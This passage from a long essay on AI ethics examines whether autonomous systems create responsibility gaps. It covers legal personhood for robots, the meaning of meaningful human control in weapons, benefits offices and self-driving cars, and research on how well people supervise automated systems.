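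Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. They may persuade themselves that nothing tragic happened, which is comfortable but false. They may accept the burden, which he calls "responsibilisation", and which exposes them to guilt and to harsh blame from others who would have chosen differently. Or they may delegate the choice. Delegating to another person only moves the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine can reduce the burden. This benefit depends on accepting the responsibility gap, because a hospital that blamed the doctor for the machine's choice would return the burden to her. He claims only that delegating to machines is sometimes worthwhile, and he expects some designs to make tragic choices harder.

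The relief that Danaher counts as a benefit can also be dangerous. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that commanders may use AI as "moral insulation". When enough calculations and confidence scores separate a commander from the killing, the violence can feel to him technically authorised rather than his own act. A doctor who chooses between two dying patients did not create the shortage, but a commander can often choose not to attack, and guilt is one of the things that might stop him. Danaher himself notes a related risk, that people who always delegate hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

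A system that ranks patients by expected years of healthy life only applies a priority that somebody chose. The hospital board that adopted it made one tragic choice for thousands of patients its members would never meet. Their choice may be easier to bear than the doctor's, but a patient's family can still ask them to justify it.

Danaher's argument is strongest against blame. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he concentrates more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. The doctor may not deserve blame, and it would be cruel to find a culprit for every death in a shortage. But Danaher gives much less reason to leave the family without the explanation that answerability requires. The first premise therefore seems right for grave decisions, provided that "answerable" does not mean "to blame".

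### Machines as legal persons

The argument's second premise would fail if a machine could answer for its own decisions, because more autonomy would no longer mean that nobody was answerable. The law already treats companies as persons, which raises the question of why it could not do the same for machines.

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The Commission was to consider, among other things, "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", according to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. A committee draft from the year before had described "electronic persons" with rights and obligations, including an obligation to make good any damage they caused.

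An electronic person with no money cannot pay for the damage it causes. Somebody would have to give it a fund or buy it insurance, so people would still be paying, and the new status would mainly determine how much. Companies can already be used to limit that amount. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, the owner of a taxi business had divided his cabs among separate corporations, which left an injured pedestrian with little to claim from the one that owned the cab. Four years after the European Parliament's suggestion, UNESCO's member states advised against legal personality for AI systems. The taxi case is a good reason for that advice, since a company could also use a robot with its own legal status to limit what injured people can claim.

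Sparrow uses punishment to examine whether a machine could be morally responsible, a question the preceding arguments leave open. He thinks that cutting a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. If we later learned that it was innocent, we would also have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it compensation. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would be no improvement, and the military reason for building it would disappear. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet these conditions.

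Being answerable for an action requires less than being punishable for it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes "responsible agency" as the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response. He readily concluded that a self-driving car lacks this ability. That conclusion is harder to reach about a language model, which can give reasons for refusing an application and revise them when the applicant objects. But those reasons may have little to do with how the system reached its decision. Even if an agency let the model reverse refusals, the applicant could still reasonably ask who gave it that power and whether they were right to do so.

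Danaher reports a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems as similar to group agents, such as companies, and to give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. The comparison is of limited help because a company can answer for a decision through its directors and staff, who can explain it, change the policy and lose their jobs over it. No machine now in use seems able to bear responsibility itself.

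### Answering without fault

Matthias says he will mostly not separate moral responsibility from legal liability. He describes being responsible either as being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, or as being a proper target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. He applies the same requirement of control to all of these. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute about machines repeats an older one over how much attitudes such as resentment and gratitude matter to responsibility.

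The requirement seems to vary with the kind of responsibility. Danaher cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five responsibility gaps. The first two columns below follow his summary, and the third addresses whether anyone could fill each gap without having controlled the outcome.

| Gap | What is missing | Could someone fill it without control over the outcome? |
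|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | No, or only unfairly |
| Compensation | Someone to pay damages | Yes, through insurance or a legal duty to pay |
| Accountability | Someone to give a public account | Yes, if she has good records and authority over the system |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent or reduce harm | Only if she has the means to prevent some harms |
| Virtue | Someone disposed to take responsibility | Yes, since people can volunteer |

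Compensation is the clearest exception to the third premise, since strict liability makes people pay without fault. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents through compulsory insurance or a tax. They think it unfair to blame the user whose car happens to hit someone, because all the other users took the same risk and were luckier. Matthias also notes that society sometimes bears the cost of an accident when nobody is at fault. A shared fund compensates the victim, but it may not satisfy people who want someone punished, a shortfall that Danaher has called a retribution gap.

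People and companies can also accept responsibility voluntarily. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google wrote, "We clearly bear some responsibility." That May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the car died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm contrasts the two responses, but both companies promised to improve their cars. That promise is as important as the statement about responsibility, because an insurer could have paid for the damaged bus, but only Google could change how its car predicted what a bus would do.

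A person must therefore have control over the particular outcome to be blamed for it, but not to be made to pay for it. Answerability falls in between because it depends on authority over the system, not control over each refusal. Nyholm adds that some responsibilities come from ownership or from a role. The law has long dealt with people who act through others, and *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recommends applying those legal doctrines to robots, as the legal scholar Neha Jain has begun to do. The third premise holds for answerability, but it requires less than Matthias and Sparrow suppose. The person must have some control over the system and a general idea of how it can go wrong.

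### Control from a distance

This weaker requirement makes the fourth premise harder to defend, because people may keep control of a system after losing control of its individual decisions. Nyholm argues that they usually do. He accepts that a self-driving car is a kind of agent, since it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But it does not choose where to go, and somebody can stop it or change its software. He therefore sees its driving as a joint activity that people start, supervise and manage, even if the car does most of the work.

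One of Nyholm's examples is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders. Nyholm holds the adult responsible. This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's example of child soldiers, because most people would also blame a warlord for what the children he armed went on to do. Sparrow could answer that the warlord is responsible for sending the children but not for each killing, which he did not order. But someone who arms a child and sends him into a village can foresee the kind of thing that will happen, and that seems enough to make the sender responsible for it.

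Nyholm also points out that unpredictability does not remove responsibility. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device driven by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though he could not have predicted it. Sparrow concedes something similar about artillery. His argument therefore depends on weapons being autonomous in a stronger sense, acting from ends of their own. If machines lack autonomy in that sense, as the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies maintains, the officer's position is closer to an artillery commander's than Sparrow thinks.

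Himmelreich (2019) disputes the fourth premise. He argues that the case for a gap rests on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He also takes steps towards the more general claim that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Officers already answer for many of the choices their soldiers make. Schieman similarly says that, in an obvious sense, people are responsible for what lethal robots do if people send them out.

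To find the responsible person, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands in general how it works. In the benefits office, the answers differ. The officer sees the letters, the head of the office can switch the system off, and the supplier understands the model. Perhaps none of them has enough control and foresight alone. But the premise is that *nobody* has enough, and institutions can be answerable, so the office and its supplier might have enough together. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that the difficulty with AI is an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap. Even so, this abundance may be little use to an applicant if each responsible person sends her to the next.

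Other critics reject the idea of a gap or see no harm in one. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that the technology creates one. As Danaher summarises his argument, if we can connect the harm to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. This argument works well for freak accidents but is less convincing when a ministry has chosen a system for which nobody can answer, since an applicant can reasonably object to that choice. According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs accepts in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that we need to see them as a problem. Champagne replies that it makes no sense to speak of a gap that leaves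 everybody unmoved, which is mostly a point about the word. Anyone who thinks a gap matters still has to say what is lost, as Sparrow does when he writes about the relatives of the dead.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either no one is to blame for a harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

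Together these objections show that the fourth premise is false of many machines, but not of all. Nyholm allows that a genuine gap could open if people lost the ability to stop or update a system. His version of the Tesla case also assumes that the person in the car is actively watching and would take over if necessary. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that it is fair to expect this of anyone when accidents are so rare. If they are right, a passenger who is nominally supervising may have almost no control, and the car company is a better candidate for responsibility.

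### One hundred extra errors

One objection is that this argument ignores how well the machine performs. Suppose that a system working alone makes errors in 2% of 10,000 cases, or 200, and that adding a human reviewer raises the rate to 3%, or 300. This could happen if she corrected 40 of the system's 200 mistakes but overturned 140 decisions that were right. How real reviewers perform is a separate, empirical question, and the objection disappears if they reduce errors. But if they add errors, an agency that keeps a reviewer only so that somebody is answerable subjects more people to wrong decisions.

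Matthias thinks that good statistics are not enough, because even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, we still do not know who is responsible for the rest. He is right, but knowing which officer signed a wrong refusal does not pay the applicant's rent. The 100 extra people might reasonably prefer a correct decision to knowing who signed a wrong one.

However, the objection depends on the assumption that the answerable person has to review each case before the decision. She could hear appeals instead. Suppose that all the errors are wrongful refusals, that half of the people affected appeal, and that she corrects 80% of the errors she reviews and, for simplicity, makes no new ones.

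| Arrangement | Errors at first | Corrected on appeal | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone, no appeals | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Human review, no appeals | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| System alone, then appeals | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Human review, then appeals | 300 | 120 | 180 |

On these figures, the office does best when it leaves the first decision to the system and makes an official answerable afterwards. That official may also prevent later errors. Suppose the office handles 10,000 cases a month, and 50 of each month's errors come from misread payslips. An official who notices the pattern and has the fault fixed after the first month prevents 550 errors over the rest of the year. The performance objection therefore counts against putting a person into every decision, but only weakly against making someone answerable.

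Appeals help only if people know about an error while there is still time to correct it. A patient whose scan wrongly shows no cancer has no reason to appeal. Matthias discusses a system for diagnosing lung cancer from microscope images, designed for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Comparing 2% with 3% misses this difference because it treats a false alarm and a missed tumour as equal errors. If the machine's 200 errors were all missed tumours and the reviewer's 300 were all false alarms, her 100 extra errors would be well worth accepting. The system Matthias describes is meant for places with no such reviewer, where the alternative to the machine may be no diagnosis.

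A graver decision makes it more important that someone is answerable, but it also makes each extra error worse, so gravity alone does not justify accepting more errors to keep someone answerable. Sending a letter to the wrong address usually does little harm, and it matters little whom to blame, whereas in war both the error and the lack of anyone to blame are extremely serious. Sparrow's argument from respect implies that a killing for which nobody answers is a wrong in itself, whatever the total number of deaths. He also reports that some writers consider smart weapons morally better than ordinary ones because they may hit the wrong people less often. If a human check led to 100 more civilian deaths, it would be hard to justify to those 100 families by the respect it showed the other victims. In his later work, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepts that the case for calling autonomous weapons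 evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thinks it strong enough to support a ban.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count a machine's errors in making them. A system that checks whether an applicant's income is below £350 a week can be found wrong 2% of the time, because that question has a right answer. People don't agree on how to decide which of two patients should have the last ventilator, so the claim that a machine performs better depends on a standard that somebody has to justify. Danaher would sometimes delegate tragic choices like this one, but a low error rate gives the least reason to delegate them. An agency should be willing to devote the most time and staff to answerability for these decisions, since it can't defend them by pointing to results.

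### Which reading the argument supports

If all four premises hold, they support the supervision reading for grave decisions. Someone must have enough control and foresight to answer for the outcome, and she can get both by monitoring the system, knowing how it tends to fail, and being able to stop it. The premises don't require her to approve each decision.

Approval may not give her much control in any case. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but Sparrow asks whether he is still responsible if the icon is wrong. The officer who refused a claim because of a misread payslip was in much the same position. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he does not expect the requirement to last, because combat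 is getting faster, enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, and once one country removes the human check, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

The premises support the decision reading only when approving the action is a person's last chance to affect it. Launching a missile that nobody can recall is one example. A refusal that the office can cancel the next morning qualifies only if the applicant would lose her home overnight.

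If the fourth premise fails, the answerability reading still holds, because it rests on the claims that someone must answer for grave decisions and that a machine cannot. Responsibility alone would then not limit autonomy, as long as some person or institution could explain and change what the system did. A stricter limit would need other grounds, such as the risk of harm or the dignity of the people affected.

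The premise is true of some machines but not others, so the argument still rules some out, often because of contracts and staffing as much as technology. A ministry could let a system send every refusal without anyone reading it first, provided the ministry had tested the system and could switch it off. It could not responsibly buy the same system from a supplier who altered it every week without telling anyone, because nobody in the ministry would know what they were answering for.

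## What counts as meaningful human control

Meaningful human control requires more than the formal authority to approve or stop a machine. The person in control must also have the understanding, time and power to use that authority effectively. The head of a benefits office who can switch off a system but does not understand its behaviour has some control over it, but not enough to answer for its refusals of benefits. The phrase comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since tried to turn it into conditions that a system can be tested against.

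### A phrase from a weapons campaign

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. In a 2011 doctrine note, the ministry had considered an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. It called letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the system assessed the laws of war properly.

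A minister could defend both statements, since somebody would still choose the aircraft's mission. Article 36 replied that a person would set some parameters for any weapon anyone envisages, and that this is clearly not enough. If it were, the promise of human control would not rule out any of those weapons.

The group Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and set three minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may have several targets, but Article 36 thought that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out several attacks that each needed fresh consideration. In a later briefing for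 members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

Campaigners and some states soon adopted the phrase, though often without saying what people were supposed to control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the weapon system, its critical functions and the individual attack as possible answers. A person can control one of these without controlling another. For example, a commander who can recall a drone at any time has some control over the weapon, but may learn of a particular attack only when it is over.

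The term "meaningful human control" has since spread to cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) applies it to authorship. A person who works with generative AI can change the prompt, reject an output or request another, but these options don't settle whether she has enough control to count as the author.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers the most influential theory of what the phrase means. It gives two reasons why having a person in the loop is not enough. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the morally important part, as when the officer decides a claim after the system has misread the payslip. Or she may have the power to intervene but misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond well under the circumstances.

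Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory adapts an account of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man may accept that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street but be unable to, because his phobia stops the process from responding to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are other people's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn each requirement into a condition on the system.

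The first condition is *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether there are children near a target. The system tracks the facts if two statements are true:

- If children were there, the system would report them.
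- If no children were there, the system would not report any.

A good record does not prove either statement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted pictures of wolves and huskies well, but did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking also requires that if the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour changes accordingly.

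The reasons a system responds to need not be its operator's. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit while its driver is in a hurry responds to the reasons of the legislators who set the limit, and it can still be under meaningful human control. Designers can also improve tracking by changing the environment instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may track well enough on a road with separate cycle lanes.

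The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, or react to her in other ways because of them. Philosophers developed the idea for cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of acting responsibly when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink.

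The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the army's responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets the full tracing requirement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A system can respond to reasons that people built into it years before, and the person who understands it may have done her work at the design stage. The theory differs in this from Article 36, which wanted a positive human action to start every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander could in principle keep control by planning a mission properly, with nobody present at the moment of attack, but in 2018 they doubted that commanders could do so in practice.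 A commander would have to judge whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether his staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. They also thought that existing robots could not track the relevant reasons on a real battlefield, so an unsupervised decision to attack there would not be under meaningful human control.

### Four properties for designers

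An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" from that description alone. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues therefore propose four properties that designers can work on. They apply these properties to a car that drives itself under a driver's supervision and to a hiring system that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice.

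| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | People define where the system can work and what it ought to do, and keep it within those limits | An employer decides whether reducing discrimination or candidates' control over how they present themselves rules out some uses of the scores |
| Compatible representations | People and the system have matching models of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge | The property is missing if the driver takes the car to be in control while its software treats her as being in control |
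| Ability and authority | The people responsible have both the means and the power to influence the system | A car that warns the driver at the last second leaves her the authority to steer but not the ability |
| Links to responsible people | People who make morally significant decisions know they are responsible, and others can find those decisions afterwards | Whoever set the pass mark knows it will exclude people, and a rejected candidate's file leads back to that decision |

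The first property extends a term from the car industry, where an operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated system is meant to function. The extension matters because people can use a tool in ways they ought not to. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but its user is responsible for not using it as one. It is much less clear who bears that responsibility for a hiring system.

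Part of the third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority, and her authority should not exceed her ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off the system's recommendations. She has enough authority, but she cannot use it well because she has not assessed the candidates. They consider all four properties necessary but do not claim that together they are sufficient.

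### An officer, a landmine and a brake

The officer in the benefits office approves all 400 decisions a day without opening a file. Her approval changes none of them, so tracking depends on how well the system follows the eligibility rules. If the system reads fortnightly wages as weekly ones, it refuses anyone who earns more than £350 but no more than £700 a fortnight, even though they are within the weekly limit of £350. It still grants claims from people who earn less, and it is right to refuse those who earn more. Tracking therefore fails for the applicants who are wrongly refused.

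The officer's role doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either. She knows that applicants will blame her, but she doesn't know how the system reads payslips. The head of the office may satisfy the condition if she has tested the system and accepts that she must answer for it. If someone also fixed the payslip fault, the office could meet both conditions, and the officer's clicks would make no difference.

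A landmine laid years earlier fails on tracking because it responds to weight rather than to the commander's reasons for laying it, and it explodes under a farmer as readily as under a soldier. The commander presumably wanted to stop enemy troops during a war, but the mine works the same way after the war ends and that reason is gone. A fence and a guard might once have made up for some of this by keeping civilians out, but fences rot and guards leave. International law already limits how long some mines may remain active. UNIDIR cites 1907 rules for unanchored sea mines and later rules for anti-personnel mines that armies deliver from a distance. A time limit improves tracking slightly, since the mine is more likely to stop working when the reason for laying it no longer applies.

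Tracing is harder to judge in this case. The commander knew what a mine does and that people would hold him responsible, so his order resembles the drunk driver's decision to drink. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. If the commander has died and nobody kept a map, there may be no such person left. A mine can therefore meet the tracing condition when it is laid but no longer meet it twenty years later.

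An automatic emergency brake can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions, even though nobody can override it in time. It tracks the driver's reason not to hit a pedestrian if it stops when someone steps into the road but not for a plastic bag. If it can't detect people in the dark, it doesn't meet the tracking condition at night. It meets the tracing condition if at least one of the manufacturer's engineers understands such limits and accepts that she may have to answer for them.

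The nearest case in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven is an aircraft's collision avoidance system, which pilots can override but normally defer to in split-second emergencies. The pilot's main duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may pass to the designers or the people who maintain the aircraft. A driver who cannot override the brake is in a similar position. Under the third property, she should not take the blame when it stops the car for no reason. The manufacturer has the relevant ability and authority, because it can change the software or recall the car.

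On this theory, the officer contributes no meaningful control despite being in the loop, and the brake can be under meaningful control even if nobody is in the loop when it acts. The decision reading of ultimate human responsibility therefore requires a human in the loop when that is not sufficient for meaningful control and not always necessary.

### Is the standard too vague?

Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" have acknowledged that it is vague. In *Evaluating human control*, Article 36 called it a placeholder, and Roff and Moyes (2016) took "meaningful" mainly as a sign that people still had to agree on a definition. UNIDIR responds that this may not matter much for a treaty, because the law of war already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. An undefined term is still less useful to engineers than to diplomats, because engineers have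 to know what to build.

Tracking and tracing make "meaningful human control" more precise, but they do not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that his weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to his reasons, however bad, and he is clearly culpable. By the same logic, a mine would pass the tracking test if the commander who laid it had wanted it to keep killing farmers for decades. This result is awkward because campaigners hoped the standard would restrain weapons.

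*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* sets out a stricter view, on which the relevant reasons are those that justify an action rather than those that motivate the person in charge. The spiteful commander's mine then fails the test. But nobody can apply this test without first deciding which reasons are good, and people disagree about that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking is not morally neutral. Two people can agree on exactly how a system behaves and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons. That seems unavoidable, but it means that an engineer who certifies meaningful human control would be making a moral judgment, which somebody should have to defend.

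A system can also track one person's reasons well and another's badly. If an official tells the benefits system to clear its backlog by Friday, the system might refuse every incomplete form. This would follow the official's instruction but defeat the ministry's reason for clearing the backlog, which was to pay people who qualified. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls the official's immediate reason proximal and the ministry's underlying reason distal, and warns that a system may track the first perfectly while failing the second.

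Both conditions also come in degrees, and neither has a threshold. A benefits system that handles 400 applications a day and responds correctly to 98% of them still gives eight people a wrong decision every day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users of the theory may need to set "a reasonable threshold" for each purpose, and that a care robot should respond more reliably to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also leave open how much control is sufficient. They argue that improving any one property makes control more meaningful, which lets a designer compare two versions of a system. But a regulator must also decide whether the better version may go into use, and the comparison doesn't settle that. Many legal standards, such as reasonable care, work without a number, but they rely on courts to settle hard cases, and the theory provides no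 equivalent of a court.

### Finding a person without power

The objection to tracing is more serious because it concerns fairness to the person identified as responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, as worded, requires understanding but not the power to prevent harm. An engineer might know that an automatic brake misses pedestrians at night, expect people to blame her, and warn her managers, who sell the car anyway. She would meet both parts of the condition even though she could not have prevented the harm.

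Employers can put people in an even weaker position. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In finance, automated systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the decisions to customers. They call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the workers remained accountable for outcomes when the authority to decide had shifted to the system. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that it happens in ordinary workplaces. A loan officer who has to explain a decision but cannot see how the system reached it does not satisfy the tracing condition, so a bank misapplies that condition if it names her as the responsible human.

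Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address the engineer's case. They insist that tracing requires people who can take steps to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterward. This is the right requirement, but their formal definition doesn't include it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues include it in their third property, which limits a person's responsibility to what she has the authority and ability to affect. With that addition, responsibility for the brake passes from the engineer to the managers who ignored her. Anyone who writes tracing into a law or contract should include the addition, because the two original clauses would let a company name the engineer as the responsible person.

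### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Sorting a driver's reasons by level is one way to make tracking testable. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons such as obeying regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. If the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way she considers smooth.

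*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. Twenty-four people used a driving simulator in which an automated system helped them steer past slower traffic on a two-lane road. On every automated drive, the system followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, and it gave no warning. Each person drove four times with shared control, in which the driver and the system both applied force to the steering wheel, and four times with traded control, in which the driver could take over the steering entirely by pushing the wheel firmly enough.

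After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The statements covered aspects of the second, third and fourth properties. The researchers left out the first because the operating domain was the same in both modes. They also recorded reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to a collision.

Drivers reacted sooner with shared control and kept a larger margin before a collision. As George and colleagues had predicted, the more drivers' steering forces opposed the system's, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. Designers can measure these opposing forces while the car is moving. The researchers also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions were associated with higher ratings for sufficient control.

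The participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university's student and research community. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The questionnaire measured whether people felt responsible, which is only part of tracing. Even so, the failed prediction suggests that asking users may be an unreliable test for meaningful human control, since a driver may feel in control because she has not yet noticed the motorcyclist.

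## How well people supervise automated systems

The drivers in that simulator had to notice an error without any warning from the system and correct it in time. If ultimate human responsibility means supervision, anyone who oversees a machine has to do much the same. Fitts's group doubted that people could do this well, and later research supports those doubts for many kinds of work, though researchers still disagree about how far they apply to experts.

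### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people run industrial plants. She observed that designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

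Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skills that monitoring does not maintain. When experienced operators adjust a process by hand, they make few changes and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again, and she has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act before getting that feel. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them manually and still had those skills, but that nobody could expect the same of their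 successors.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when it stops working.

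The half-hour limit applies less directly to the benefits officer, who has a constant flow of files to read, but another of Bainbridge's points does apply to her. An organisation often installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, taking more factors into account in less time. Bainbridge calls supervising such a computer an "impossible task". A person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if her judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

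Supervising an automated system is more feasible when the person can get information the system doesn't have. For example, an officer who phones an employer about a strange payslip can correct the system even if the officer is no better at applying the rules.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested a similar concern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one design as more automated than another if the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or if it took over a later stage, such as selecting a decision. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment by automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. The result can range from −1, when more automation always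 goes with worse performance, to 1, when it always goes with better performance.

When more of the task was automated, people tended to perform better while the automation worked (average 0.51) but worse after it broke down and they had to do the task themselves (average −0.34). They also tended to be less aware of the situation, although several experiments found no such effect and two found the opposite. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the pattern to felling trees, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

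The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that compared designs that stopped at analysis with designs that selected the action, the average after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so this is more a promising hypothesis than a finding. If it is right, an officer who has been deciding claims herself, using an income the system calculated, will cope better when the system goes down than one who has been approving its recommendations.

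Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the trade-off exists in complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how participants coped after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation made no difference.

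Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

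Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation was a computerised aid that helped crews follow procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the simulated plant failed. It is therefore unsurprising that the aid did not make the crews worse at handling the valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and only eight crews worked under each ordering of the conditions, which may be too few to reveal a difference. In the awareness test, crews were asked which measurements were important, but a crew can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' ratings of their own performance did fit the trade-off.

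These criticisms are convincing, but evidence about experts is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the evidence is better for simple tasks that people can learn in a few hours. Approving letters in an office is probably more like those tasks than like running a nuclear plant.

### Following a machine that is wrong

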